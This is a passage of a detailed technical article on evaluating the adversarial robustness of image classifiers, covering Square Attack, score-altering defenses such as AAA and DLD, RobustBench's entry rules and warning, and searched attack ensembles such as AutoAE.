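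The actual algorithm does worse than this because it compares each new square with the lowest margin seen so far, rather than with a fresh reading of the current image. A single unusually low reading therefore sets the threshold that later squares have to beat. After 100 readings of images with a true margin near 6, the lowest will typically be about 2.5. A square that lowers the true margin by 0.1 then has about a 0.7% chance of acceptance, and one that raises it by 0.1 has about a 0.5% chance. The attack rejects nearly every square, and the few it accepts are almost as likely to raise the true margin as to lower it.

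Averaging 20 readings per image reduces the noise by a factor of about 4.5 but takes 20 times as many queries. Noise interferes less with large squares, because they can change the margin by more than the noise does, and most with the small squares used late in the run.

### Defenses that mislead with altered scores

A defense can also alter the scores systematically, leaving the classifier and its labels unchanged. The best-known example is the Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), which Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, proposed for models that outsiders can only query. Its linear version divides the margin into intervals of length τ and reverses the trend inside each one:

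displayed margin = 2τ⌊m/τ⌋ + τ − m

where m is the true margin and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With the default τ = 6, a true margin of 5 appears as 1, and a true margin of 4 appears as 2. A square that lowers the margin from 5 to 4 seems to have made things worse, so Square Attack rejects it. The displayed margin stays positive whenever the true margin is positive, and the label does not change.

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, a network with AAA kept 80.59% accuracy under 2,500 queries of Square Attack, compared with 67.44% for the best adversarially trained network that Chen and colleagues tested. They acknowledge that AAA "does not improve the commonly-studied worst-case robustness".

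Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, compared several such defenses on one CIFAR-10 network. Their own method, the Gradient Confusion Defense (GCD), chooses scores whose gradient points away from the true one. Square Attack had 1,000 queries and an l∞ limit of 0.05, about 13 brightness levels:

| Defense | What it changes | Success rate of Square Attack |
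|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.38% |
| Random Noise Defense | Adds noise to the image | 80.52% |
| Boundary Defense | Adds noise to the logits | 64.09% |
| AAA, sine version | Reverses part of the margin's trend | 43.41% |
| GCD | Misdirects the gradient of the scores | 30.71% |

Against GCD, the successful attacks took 11 queries on average, compared with 112 on the undefended network. Most of the successes against GCD probably came from the initial stripes and the first large squares rather than the later search.

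Javeri and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how often a random search makes the wrong decision. If every score comes from the altered model and the steps are very small, the probability of an error is at least θ/π, where θ is the angle between the true gradient and the gradient implied by the scores, so at 90 degrees the bound is one half. In ten CIFAR-10 attacks the average angle was 25 to 28 degrees, which corresponds to an error rate of about 15%. The full bound subtracts a correction that grows with the step length and the number of input values. Square Attack takes long steps, so the theorem may guarantee very little for it, and the measured success rates are better evidence.

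### Do altered scores protect against a white-box attacker?

A defense that changes the scores but never the label has the same adversarial examples as the original classifier, and therefore the same robust accuracy. A white-box attacker can remove the change, attack the original classifier and submit the resulting images to the defended one.

*Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) shows how far accuracy under Square Attack can exceed true robust accuracy. The defense, DLD, makes the displayed margin jump between two branches, so an attacker cannot tell whether a lower margin means progress. On RegNet-Y, an ImageNet network, with an l∞ limit of 0.05 and 2,500 queries, accuracy under Square Attack was 3.1% without a defense and 76.4% with DLD. But DLD preserves the network's predicted labels, so the images that fooled the undefended network also fool the defended one. The defended network's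 true robust accuracy is therefore at most 3.1%.

Noise is slightly different because it can change the predicted label, so an adversarial example very close to the boundary may fail on some draws. An attacker can address this by averaging gradients or pushing the image further past the boundary. Random noise on the logits is even easier to handle in a white-box attack, because the attacker can compute the logits without it.

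Score-altering defenses may still be useful to a company that wants to make its online model harder to attack, but attackers can adapt to them. Fu and colleagues modified Square Attack to alternate between seeking lower and higher margins, which reduced RegNet-Y's accuracy with linear AAA from 79.9% to 17.5%. With the sine version, which Chen and colleagues designed to resist adaptive attacks, accuracy fell from 61.7% to 41.5%.

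DLD held up better, with a lowest accuracy of 66.3% under a version of Square Attack that sometimes accepts a worse square. That version is weak, and even the undefended network kept 61.5% accuracy against it. DLD added only about five points, so most of the 66.3% reflects the attack's weakness. DLD has no effect on decision-based attacks, although Chen and colleagues point out that these need thousands of queries where score-based attacks may need dozens.

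Altered scores can also make the comparison between white-box and black-box attacks unreliable. If an evaluator runs APGD through the linear AAA formula, the gradient inside each interval points the wrong way, and the same scores steer Square Attack's search the wrong way too. Both attacks could then fail, leaving a very high measured accuracy and no warning.

### Interpreting the comparison

| Result | Justified conclusion |
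|---|---|
| Square Attack beats cross-entropy PGD, but a white-box attack with another loss or chosen targets beats both | The cross-entropy score was too high. The model has usable gradients, and the lowest combined score is the one to report. |
| Square Attack beats every white-box attack by a wide margin, and other losses and a few restarts barely help | Gradient obfuscation is likely. The model needs an adaptive attack, and Square Attack's own score may also be far too high. |
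| Square Attack leads by a point or two, and a few restarts close most of the gap | The white-box search was too short. This is not evidence of obfuscation. |
| Square Attack trails the white-box attacks by 6 to 14 points on CIFAR-10 | This is normal for a robust model, but it does not rule out a white-box error. |
| Square Attack breaks few images and a white-box attack breaks nearly all | The model is not robust. Square Attack's failure has no bearing on that conclusion. |
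| Both kinds of attack fail on a randomized model | The result is inconclusive until the attacks average over enough random draws. |
| Both kinds of attack fail on a model that alters its scores | The result is inconclusive until someone attacks the classifier without the alteration. |

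## How does RobustBench use AutoAttack and the Square Attack warning?

Croce and colleagues run AutoAttack on every model submitted to RobustBench. AutoAttack issues a warning if Square Attack breaks more than a small number of images that the three white-box attacks missed. The warning is one of several rules the researchers introduced after studying the faults of earlier benchmarks.

### Earlier leaderboards

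The website RobustML collected claims about published defenses and other researchers' attempts to break them. It ran no attacks itself, so if no outside researchers had tested a claim, the only evidence for it came from the defense's designers. Croce and colleagues note that outside evaluations were too infrequent. The attacks also differed between defenses, which made the scores hard to compare.

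DEEPSEC, a benchmark by Ling and colleagues, ran many attacks against many defenses. Carlini criticized it on three grounds:

- It averaged a model's results over several attacks instead of reporting the worst case.
- It tested models under threat models that differed from the ones used in training.
- Some of its changes to the images were excessively large.

The last problem would occur with an l∞ limit of half the brightness range, which would let an attacker turn every photograph into the same flat gray. A model can give that gray image only one label, so no model's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 could exceed 10%.

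Chen and Gu built a leaderboard around RayS, their own decision-based attack, whose results obfuscated gradients and altered scores cannot distort. But the leaderboard relied on this one gradient-free attack, so its figures could be only as accurate as RayS. Croce and colleagues consider RayS state of the art among attacks of its type, but they found that the robust accuracies it produced tended to be higher than those in the defenses' original papers. Square Attack, when used alone, has a similar limitation on ordinary robust CIFAR-10 models.

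Other comparisons were too narrow or too brief. Competitions at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference ranked defenses in 2017 and 2018 but could not include any that appeared after the deadline. Dong and colleagues compared only three l∞ defenses and two l2 defenses on CIFAR-10, and in a few cases measured higher robustness than the original papers had.

Researchers who designed attacks also lacked a good test. They usually tried a new l∞ attack on the Mądry and TRADES models, and reusing the same two models can favor attacks that happen to suit those models. On the Mądry model for CIFAR-10, the top two attacks differed by 0.03 percentage points, or three images. RobustBench's Model Zoo, a collection of downloadable models, gives researchers many more models to attack.

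RobustBench directly succeeded AutoAttack's own leaderboard. According to a September 2021 announcement in AutoAttack's documentation, as indexed by the open-source software catalog Ecosyste.ms, Croce and Hein no longer maintained their CIFAR results and referred readers to RobustBench.

### Three restrictions on entry

RobustBench accepts only models for which its maintainers expect a standard evaluation to be reliable.

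A model's gradients with respect to the image must generally be non-zero. A model that rounds its input to a few levels breaks this rule because its scores form a staircase, as in the earlier example. Three of AutoAttack's four attacks would be useless against it, and its robustness score would depend on Square Attack alone. Croce and colleagues argue that gradient-free attacks are weaker than gradient-based ones, and that approximating the missing gradient is hard to standardize. They also knew of no defense that achieved competitive robustness through zero gradients alone, so the rule probably excluded little of value.

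The model must also be deterministic. Attacks can often overcome randomness by averaging gradients over several runs, but this is sometimes insufficient. Randomness also makes the meaning of robust accuracy less clear. If a randomized model labels an altered image correctly in 90% of runs, ten runs will include at least one error about 65% of the time, so whether the attack counts as successful depends on the number of runs. Croce and colleagues accept that randomness can improve robustness and support formal guarantees, but they had no reliable standard test for randomized models.

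Finally, the model must not run an optimization loop when it classifies an image. Some defenses adjust each image over many steps before labeling it, and an attacker who wants the gradient has to work backward through all of them, which is difficult or takes an extreme amount of computation. If each classification took 50 steps, and each step took as much computation as one ordinary forward pass, AutoAttack's 6,900 forward passes would become the equivalent of 345,000. Evaluators usually need several hand-crafted losses for such a defense.

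These rules make the leaderboard less complete. Croce and colleagues acknowledged that they may introduce bias, but preferred reliable scores to a benchmark that accepted every defense and greatly overstated the robustness of some. They promised to lift a restriction once a reliable standard test became available. All three rules were still in the project's documentation in May 2026.

Square Attack is still necessary under these restrictions. The k-WTA network satisfies all three, since it is deterministic, has no optimization loop and has non-zero gradients, but those gradients are misleading. No simple entry rule would have excluded it.

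### From submission to score

To enter a model in RobustBench, a designer needs a public paper and a checkpoint, the file of trained weights. RobustBench provides a function that runs the evaluation and saves the results in a short record. The designer adds the remaining details, including the robust accuracy claimed in the paper, and submits them through a form in the project's code repository.

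The downloadable record for a CIFAR-10 model by Rice, Wong and Kolter lists its accuracy as 85.34% on unaltered images, 58% under attack according to their paper, and 53.42% under AutoAttack. The paper's attack figure was about four and a half points too high.

The maintainers then run AutoAttack independently. A designer may keep the checkpoint private by sending it only to the maintainers, but the model then appears only on the leaderboard and not in the Model Zoo. If designers have run AutoAttack themselves, the maintainers may temporarily list the model without a checkpoint, but they mark the result as unverified and reserve the right to remove it.

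RobustBench computes its CIFAR-10 scores on all 10,000 test images. Its tutorial shows why a quick test is not enough, using a model by Carmon and colleagues with an official score of 59.53%. On 50 images, the model's accuracy is 58% under ordinary PGD and 52% under two versions of APGD together. The full AutoAttack is stronger than either, so the official score is higher only because it was measured on a different set of images. With 50 images, the standard error is about seven percentage points.

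### What the columns show

RobustBench gives each model's accuracy on unaltered images, its robust accuracy under AutoAttack and its best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure from AutoAttack or any other accepted evaluation. A further column, "AA eval. potentially unreliable", contains the warning. The remaining columns give the architecture, the place of publication and whether the designers used extra training data. These are five entries from the CIFAR-10 l∞ leaderboard in April 2026:

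| Rank | Model | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | Best known | Potentially unreliable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bartoldson et al., WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% | no |
| 2 | MeanSparse, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% | no |
| 16 | Stable Neural ODE | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% | yes |
| 79 | Mądry et al. | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% | unknown |
| 94 | k-WTA | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% | yes |

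RobustBench ranks models by their best known robust accuracy. If it used only AutoAttack results, MeanSparse would be first and Stable Neural ODE fifth, so outside evaluations have changed the order near the top.

Sixteen of the 99 entries have a best known accuracy below their AutoAttack score. The two figures are equal for the other 83, but in some cases this may only be because nobody has submitted a stronger attack.

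For one small certified network, the leaderboard also gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. A formal proof shows that the accuracy is at least 32.24%, and AutoAttack shows that it is at most 32.64%, so the true value lies within a 0.4-point range.

Seven entries, including k-WTA, use an l∞ limit of 0.031 instead of 8/255 (about 0.0314). This gives those models a slight advantage, and the site notes it under each title.

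### When the warning fires

The rule compares robust accuracy before and after the last attack:

(accuracy after the three white-box attacks) − (accuracy after Square Attack) > 0.2 percentage points

On 10,000 test images, the warning appears if Square Attack breaks more than 20 images that APGD-CE, APGD-T and FAB-T all failed to break. For example, if the white-box attacks leave 6,000 images unbroken, the warning appears when Square Attack reduces that number to 5,979 or fewer. ImageNet evaluations use 5,000 images, so breaking 11 is enough to trigger the warning.

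The k-WTA network prompted the rule. Square Attack had lowered its robust accuracy by over ten points further than the white-box attacks had, at least 50 times the threshold that Croce and colleagues chose. A threshold this low will also flag models whose scores are only slightly too high. It would probably flag several of the MNIST models discussed earlier, but RobustBench has no MNIST leaderboard.

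After a warning, the maintainers mark the entry, run further attacks themselves and invite others to do the same. For k-WTA, they only increased Square Attack's restarts from one to 30, which lowered robust accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%. Tramèr and colleagues' adaptive attack lowered another k-WTA network's robust accuracy to 0.16%, but the site mentions this result only in a note and does not use it in the ranking. A warning does not remove an entry or change its AutoAttack score, and the best known robust accuracy falls only if a further attack succeeds.

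The rule can also miss errors. The two MeanSparse models on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard have no warning, although gradient attacks adapted to the defense lowered their scores by 2.2 and 3.1 points.

### The other automatic checks

AutoAttack also warns the user about several conditions that may make its standard version unsuitable:

- Different outputs for the same image, which indicate a randomized model. The user should switch to the rand version.
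- Images on which the gradient is zero.
- Gradient calculations during classification, a sign of an optimization loop.
- Outputs that look like probabilities. AutoAttack expects logits, which are less prone to harmful rounding.

The first three correspond to RobustBench's entry restrictions, so designers can check before submitting whether their model is likely to qualify. Designers can usually fix the last easily by removing the final conversion and rerunning the evaluation.

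### Standings in 2026

The table below shows the top three entries for each dataset under l∞ limits. The CIFAR figures come from the leaderboards in April 2026, and the ImageNet figures come from the Model Zoo's list in May. The Model Zoo omits some leaderboard models, including any whose designers kept the checkpoint private.

| Dataset and limit | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson et al., WideResNet-94-16: 73.71% | MeanSparse, WideResNet-94-16: 73.10% | Bartoldson et al., WideResNet-82-8: 71.59% |
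| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Wang et al., WideResNet-70-16: 42.66% | MeanSparse, WideResNet-70-16: 42.25% | MixedNUTS: 41.80% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | MIMIR, Swin-L: 59.68% | Liu et al., Swin-L: 59.56% | MeanSparse, Swin-L: 58.92% |

The ImageNet limit is half the CIFAR limit, so the scores don't show that ImageNet models are more robust than CIFAR-100 models. The first two ImageNet models are practically tied, as their 0.12-point difference amounts to six of the 5,000 images.

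The highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen substantially but slowly. It was 65.87% on the site's front page in late 2020 and 66.56% in the 2021 version of the RobustBench paper, and it has since risen by about seven points.

The ten highest-ranked CIFAR-10 models all depend on synthetic training images, either directly or through a model they build on. The top model used 300 million. RobustBench mentions these images in a note under the title but does not count them in its "extra data" column. *Rethinking RobustBench* (2025) asks whether synthetic images that closely resemble the test set give such models an unfair advantage. This concern is separate from attack strength, since even a perfect attack would not reveal any such advantage.

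Few RobustBench entries carry the Square Attack warning. The 2021 paper reported one, k-WTA. By April 2026, two of the 99 CIFAR-10 entries had the warning (k-WTA and Stable Neural ODE), and none of the 38 CIFAR-100 entries did.

These totals may be too low, because 32 CIFAR-10 entries and six CIFAR-100 entries have the status "unknown". All of these entries come from papers that first appeared in 2020 or earlier, except for an ordinary network included for comparison. The maintainers probably evaluated them before AutoAttack gained its automatic checks in September 2021.

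The Atzmon model is one of the cases where it is unknown whether the warning applies. It would apply if Square Attack alone broke more than 20 of the 51 images that FAB-T missed but other attacks in the ensemble broke.

About 2% of the entries with a known status have a warning. This low rate is unsurprising because most of the leading models use forms of adversarial training, which usually leaves gradients that white-box attacks can follow.

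### Is RobustBench still maintained?

AutoAttack is still the standard evaluation. Croce and colleagues said they would replace it if another standardized attack with no settings to tune consistently did better on many models using a similar amount of computation.

The RobustBench site remains online but shows little sign of recent work. No entry in the CIFAR leaderboards or the ImageNet list has a publication date after 2024. Ecosyste.ms dates the last change to RobustBench's code to 31 March 2025. In February 2026, SourcePulse's project statistics page, *robustbench by RobustBench*, still listed the last change as 11 months earlier and rated the project "Inactive". The last recorded change to AutoAttack's code was on 16 May 2024.

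The project has not formally closed and still invites new models and attacks in its documentation. But the leaderboard may be missing defenses or attacks published in 2025 or 2026, so the first-ranked model is not necessarily the most robust one available. Newer attacks could also lower the best known scores of old entries.

### Are the attacks too strong?

In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz and colleagues (2021) argued that AutoAttack's changes to images at ε = 8/255 are unrealistically strong. In their experiments, even simple detection algorithms recognized the altered images almost perfectly, and they said that people could too. Other attacks succeeded about as often but were much harder to detect. They also argued that results on small CIFAR-10 images do not carry over well to higher resolutions, where gradient-based attacks seemed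 even easier to detect.

These findings matter to anyone using a leaderboard score to predict how a system will perform in practice. For example, a company that screens incoming images might block most standard AutoAttack examples before they reach the classifier, and its main risk could come from subtler attacks.

Changes that are easy to detect do not make the robust accuracy scores wrong, because RobustBench measures whether any change within the limit can fool the classifier. The limits are meant to preserve the true label, not to make every change invisible. A classifier combined with a detector would be a different defense, and a fair test would use an attacker who tries to fool both.

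Croce and colleagues call robustness to small l_p changes "necessary but not sufficient", and warn that a high score does not guarantee safety in deployment because real threats may be quite different.

An example from their tutorial supports this warning. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, an ordinary network with no adversarial robustness labels 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained models label only 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Adversarial training helps on average across the full set of image corruptions, but the l∞ ranking would be a poor guide for a company choosing a classifier for foggy conditions.

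## How accurate is the ensemble for adversarially trained models?

For most adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, stronger attacks published since AutoAttack have lowered its estimate of robust accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points (ten of the 10,000 test images). Square Attack barely improves the estimate for these models, although it takes nearly half of the ensemble's running time.

These figures count only the errors that a later attack has exposed, so the true error may be larger.

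### What the other attacks add to APGD-T

The CIFAR-10 model by Carmon and colleagues is typical. Square Attack alone leaves 66.63% robust accuracy, APGD-T leaves 59.54% and the full ensemble leaves 59.53%. The other three attacks together break one image that APGD-T missed. Croce and Hein obtained similar results on other robust models:

| Model | Square Attack | APGD-T | All four | Images APGD-T missed |
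|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon et al. | 66.63% | 59.54% | 59.53% | 1 |
| Hendrycks et al. | 61.99% | 54.94% | 54.92% | 2 |
| Engstrom et al. | 58.12% | 49.32% | 49.25% | 7 |
| Mądry et al. | 53.10% | 44.28% | 44.04% | 24 |
| Ding et al. | 55.53% | 41.74% | 41.44% | 30 |

The last column is an upper limit on Square Attack's marginal contribution, because APGD-CE or FAB-T may have broken some of the same images. Across the 15 most robust CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested at ε = 8/255, the median is two images and the maximum is 30. On the five CIFAR-10 models they tested for l2 robustness, the other attacks broke no image that APGD-T had missed.

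For some less robust models, the ensemble breaks many more images that APGD-T missed. On Wang and Zhang's first model, it broke 426 such images. FAB-T broke at least 242 of them, so Square Attack may have added little even there.

### Removing the attacks one at a time

In their 2025 ablation study, Melis and colleagues measured what each component of AutoAttack adds. They tested three robust models from RobustBench: a WideResNet-28-10, a smaller PreActResNet-18 and XCiT-L12, a vision transformer. They also tested a ResNet-18 with k-WTA as an example of gradient obfuscation.

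The evaluation started with APGD-CE alone, then added APGD-T, FAB-T and Square Attack in the usual order. Random starting points and gradient averaging were also switched on and off. Each run used the same 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.

The table shows how many of the 1,000 images each model got wrong under the l∞ limit of 8/255, including those it mislabeled without an attack. These runs used random starting points and no averaging.

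| Attacks | WideResNet-28-10 | PreActResNet-18 | XCiT-L12 | k-WTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 286 | 388 | 400 | 656 |
| APGD-CE and APGD-T | 322 | 414 | 419 | 767 |
| The above and FAB-T | 322 | 414 | 420 | 767 |
| All four | 322 | 414 | 420 | 863 |
| Square Attack's share of total time | 49% | 44% | 49% | 48% |

On the three robust models, the first two attacks accounted for nearly all the broken images and took about a quarter of the total time. In the 24 runs of the full sequence on these models, across both norms and all settings, FAB-T broke one further image in five runs and none in the rest. Square Attack broke one further image in one run.

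On the k-WTA network, Square Attack broke 96 images that the white-box attacks had missed, and between 97 and 109 in the other settings. FAB-T again broke none.

Random starting points had little effect, usually changing the result by at most one image on the robust models. The test of gradient averaging provides little evidence about the kind of averaging that AutoAttack uses against randomized defenses. Averaging over 20 passes should make each gradient take about 20 times as many passes, but the average number of passes for APGD-CE on the WideResNet rose only from 196 to 197.

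The sample is also too small to rule out a modest contribution from Square Attack. If Square Attack would break 20 additional images in the full test set of 10,000, the most that RobustBench allows without a warning, a random sample of 1,000 would contain none of them about 12% of the time. Croce and Hein's results on the full test set are better evidence that Square Attack usually breaks fewer than 20 additional images.

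### Can evaluators drop Square Attack?

Melis and colleagues recommend running only APGD-CE and APGD-T on standard robust models, and the whole ensemble when an evaluator suspects gradient obfuscation. Running only those two attacks would cut the running time by about three quarters and barely change the scores of the three robust models.

It is hard to know when to suspect obfuscation. RobustBench's warning depends on Square Attack's result, so an evaluator who skips the attack won't get the warning. The designers of k-WTA believed that their network did not obfuscate gradients, so under this advice they could reasonably have chosen the shorter test.

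Researchers rely on Square Attack as a safeguard. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) argues that obfuscated gradients are unlikely to have inflated its scores, partly because AutoAttack includes Square Attack. This is reasonable for a new variant of adversarial training, but the number of images that Square Attack broke after the white-box attacks would be more informative than the final score alone, and a paper could easily report it.

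*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) describes a defense that trains a network to have small cross-entropy gradients. Such training could weaken APGD-CE without removing the adversarial examples, so the evaluation also needs attacks that don't depend on that loss. The paper cites AutoAttack's targeted, boundary and gradient-free attacks for this purpose. It also reports that the plus version of AutoAttack raised attack success by only 0.08% and took more than five times as long as the standard version.

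A faster safeguard would be to run Square Attack on a random sample of the images that survive the white-box attacks. The k-WTA network would fail this test almost immediately, since Square Attack broke 96 of its 233 surviving images. Testing a tenth of the surviving images would save roughly 40% of the total time on the three robust models. A sample that size would not reliably detect a contribution near RobustBench's threshold of 0.2 points, but an error that small matters much less than the error on k-WTA.

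### Adding MultiTargeted

Gowal, Rebuffi and their colleagues evaluated their own models with a combination of AutoAttack and MultiTargeted, an attack that runs PGD toward each wrong class in turn. Croce and colleagues list the combined results for the three leading CIFAR-10 entries of 2021:

| Entry | AutoAttack | With MultiTargeted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi et al., WideResNet-70-16 | 66.58% | 66.56% | 2 images |
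| Gowal et al., WideResNet-70-16 | 65.88% | 65.87% | 1 image |
| Rebuffi et al., WideResNet-106-16 | 64.64% | 64.58% | 6 images |

MultiTargeted is much like APGD-T, which already targets all nine wrong classes on CIFAR-10. The small gains show that more attacks of this kind find few additional adversarial examples on these models. They are weaker evidence about whether any adversarial examples exist that every gradient attack would miss.

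### Composite Adversarial Attacks

*Composite Adversarial Attacks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses automatic search to choose attacks and runs them in a chain, so that each one starts from the altered image produced by the one before, whereas AutoAttack starts each attack afresh. A chain can help when the first attack moves an image close to a decision boundary and the next moves it across. A projection after each attack keeps the total change within the limit.

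A genetic algorithm chose the attacks, their order, their number of steps and how much each could change an image. It kept sequences of attacks that caused the model to misclassify many images with few gradient computations, then altered and recombined them. The search used 4,000 CIFAR-10 training images and took three days on one GPU.

The best l∞ chain was MultiTargeted for 50 steps, MultiTargeted again for 25, and PGD with the CW loss for 125. Mao and colleagues also ran the shorter chains that skip some of these attacks. They counted 800 gradient computations per image for all the chains together, compared with 4,850 for the version of AutoAttack they tested.

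They found this chain on one adversarially trained model and applied it unchanged to others. It lowered the Carmon model's score from 59.53% to 59.45%, or by eight images. A separate search on the Carmon model reached 59.38%, which is 15 images below AutoAttack. Among adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, the largest improvement was on the one by Ding and colleagues, where the two versions broke 57 and 75 more images than AutoAttack.

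The l∞ search included the black-box attack SPSA among its candidates, and the l2 search included Square Attack, also a black-box attack, but neither was in the winning chains.

### AutoAE

Liu, Peng and Tang (2023), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, used a simpler search called AutoAE. Like AutoAttack, it runs its attacks separately. It builds the ensemble by repeatedly adding the attack that breaks the most additional images per step. If one attack would break 40 more images in 100 steps and another would break 20 more in 25 steps, AutoAE adds the second, because it breaks 0.8 images per step instead of 0.4.

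An ensemble built with this rule is mathematically guaranteed to break at least 63% as many images as the best possible ensemble with the same candidate attacks and number of steps, on the model and images used for the search. The guarantee is far too loose to settle differences of a few images, and it does not cover other models or adversarial examples that all the candidates miss.

The l∞ ensemble contains APGD-CE for 32 steps, FAB for 63, APGD with the DLR loss for 160 and MultiTargeted for 378, a total of 633. Square Attack was not among the candidates. Liu and colleagues tested AutoAE on 45 leading RobustBench models and improved on the best known result for 29 of them. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results under l∞ limits:

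| Model | AutoAttack | Composite, searched for this model | AutoAE | Lowest known in the study | Images below AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi et al., WideResNet-70-16 | 66.58% | – | 66.53% | 66.53% | 5 |
| Gowal et al., WideResNet-70-16 | 65.88% | 65.87% | 65.83% | 65.83% | 5 |
| Gowal et al., WideResNet-28-10 | 62.80% | 62.77% | 62.79% | 62.76% | 4 |
| Zhang et al. (2021) | 59.64% | – | 59.18% | 59.18% | 46 |
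| Carmon et al. | 59.53% | 59.38% | 59.38% | 59.38% | 15 |

On 17 of the 20 models in this group, AutoAE broke at most nine more images than AutoAttack. The median difference was between five and six images. On 11 of the 15 l2 models, the two ensembles gave the same score.

The composite attack and AutoAE both reduced the Carmon model's robust accuracy to 59.38%. The results may match because few adversarial examples remain to be found, or because both use MultiTargeted and other closely related gradient attacks and so miss the same ones.

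AutoAttack's error seems to be larger on ImageNet. On each of five models, AutoAE broke between 9 and 72 more of the 5,000 test images than AutoAttack did. Mao and colleagues also found larger improvements on ImageNet, including a drop in robust accuracy from 40.03% to 38.30% on a sample of 1,000 images. One possible reason is that APGD-T and FAB-T target only nine of the 999 wrong classes.

Two of the AutoAE results need independent confirmation. First, AutoAE lowered the robust accuracy of a model by Rice and colleagues from 67.68% to 64.40% under the l2 limit, although none of the other 14 l2 models changed by more than 0.1 points. Second, Liu and colleagues built a special ensemble for the leading Rebuffi model and reported 46.3% robust accuracy, 20 points below the result of their general ensemble. Such a large improvement is surprising because the special ensemble drew on the same candidate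 attacks. If correct, it would mean that AutoAttack had missed about 2,000 adversarial examples on what was then the top entry. The paper covers this result in only a short paragraph and doesn't explain what the special ensemble did differently.

### Faster tests and new individual attacks

*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) argues that running AutoAttack often takes longer than training the model. It proposes a new loss for a single white-box attack and reports better results than existing individual attacks. A strong individual attack can save a lot of time, but to replace AutoAttack it would need to match the whole ensemble on unfamiliar models.

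Claims that one attack beats another also depend on how researchers compare them. *AttackBench* (2024) reports that papers often give competing attacks different settings and different numbers of passes through the model. It compares gradient-based attacks under the same limit on passes and measures how close each comes to the best solution found. It also finds errors in attack code that prevented many attacks from finding better solutions or from running at all. A new attack's advantage may therefore come partly from a poor implementation of its competitor.

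Evaluators can save much more time if they accept a larger error. For an analysis of robustness by class, Croce and colleagues ran APGD-T with 20 iterations for each of three targets. On average, the result was within 0.5 points of the full evaluation.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) similarly saved computation by omitting FAB and reducing the number of attack steps from 100 to 40, while keeping Square Attack. Its scores were about half a percentage point higher than those on RobustBench, or around 50 images in the full CIFAR-10 test set. The paper argues that this does not affect its comparisons because it used the same test for every model. That is true only if the weaker test overstates every model's robustness by about the same amount.

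### Random seeds and running times

AutoAttack's results hardly change when it runs again with a different random seed. Croce and colleagues evaluated four models with four seeds each, using one Tesla V100 GPU:

| Model | Dataset and norm | Mean robust accuracy | Standard deviation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal et al., WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10, l∞ | 62.82% | 0.016 points | 11.8 hours |
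| Rebuffi et al., WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10, l2 | 78.80% | 0.000 points | 15.1 hours |
| Wu et al., WideResNet-34-10 | CIFAR-100, l∞ | 28.84% | 0.018 points | 6.6 hours |
| Salman et al., ResNet-18 | ImageNet, l∞ | 25.31% | 0.010 points | 1.6 hours |

The standard deviation across seeds is less than two images on the CIFAR models and about half an image on the ImageNet model. Software versions can matter more than the seed. Switching versions of two common libraries changed one ImageNet model's accuracy on unaltered images by up to 0.16 points, or eight of 5,000 images, so RobustBench specifies which versions evaluators should use.

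If Square Attack took the same share of time as in the Cagliari study, it accounted for nearly six of the 11.8 hours on the Gowal model. Most laboratories can spare the computing time for one such evaluation, but the hours add up for researchers who compare dozens of training methods.

Small variation between seeds shows that the result is repeatable, but it could still be wrong, because AutoAttack could miss the same adversarial examples every time. The best known score on the Gowal model is 62.76%, about six images below the four-seed mean and well outside the variation between seeds.

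### Do small gaps on the leaderboard mean anything?

Most gaps between neighboring entries are larger than AutoAttack's measured error. Among the top 20 CIFAR-10 entries in the 2021 RobustBench paper, the median gap was 0.37 points, or 37 images. Five of the 19 gaps were smaller than ten images, and one pair was tied.

AutoAttack's errors change the order of two models only if it overstates one model's robust accuracy by more than the other's. In the AutoAE study, the order changed for only one neighboring pair among the 20 CIFAR-10 models. AutoAttack put the Zhang model 11 images ahead of the Carmon model, but AutoAE put it 20 images behind.

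The ranking is less certain on ImageNet. AutoAE found at least nine additional adversarial examples for every ImageNet model it attacked, which is more than the six images that separate the current top two models.

The choice of test images is a larger source of uncertainty. If two CIFAR-10 models have nearly equal scores, but on 10% of the images one is robust and the other is not, the standard error of the gap between their scores is about 0.32 points. Even with a perfect attack, a gap of less than about 0.6 points could easily disappear or reverse on a new set of 10,000 images. Most neighboring entries in the 2021 top 20 were closer than that.

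### Are searched ensembles fitted to a few models?

An automatic search can find attacks that work better on the models used in the search than on others. To guard against this, Liu and colleagues built their l∞ ensemble on a model ranked only 49th, used training images for the search, and then applied the ensemble unchanged to much stronger models. The improvements were small but consistent, which is good evidence that the ensemble was not fitted to one network.

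Mao and colleagues also reported that their chains transferred well to other architectures and datasets, but acknowledged that they might not transfer to other defenses.

Scionis and colleagues tested this more directly in 2026. They searched for ensembles of minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest successful change, and kept some models out of the search. In one threat model, three of these held-out models had robust accuracies of 57.9%, 67.8% and 67.8% under AutoAttack, and 57.9%, 67.9% and 67.8% under the searched ensemble with 12,000 queries, so the ensemble had no advantage. In another, robust accuracy was 0.8 points lower under the ensemble than under AutoAttack for all three. The difference was 1.0 point for one of the models used in the search, which suggests at most slight overfitting.

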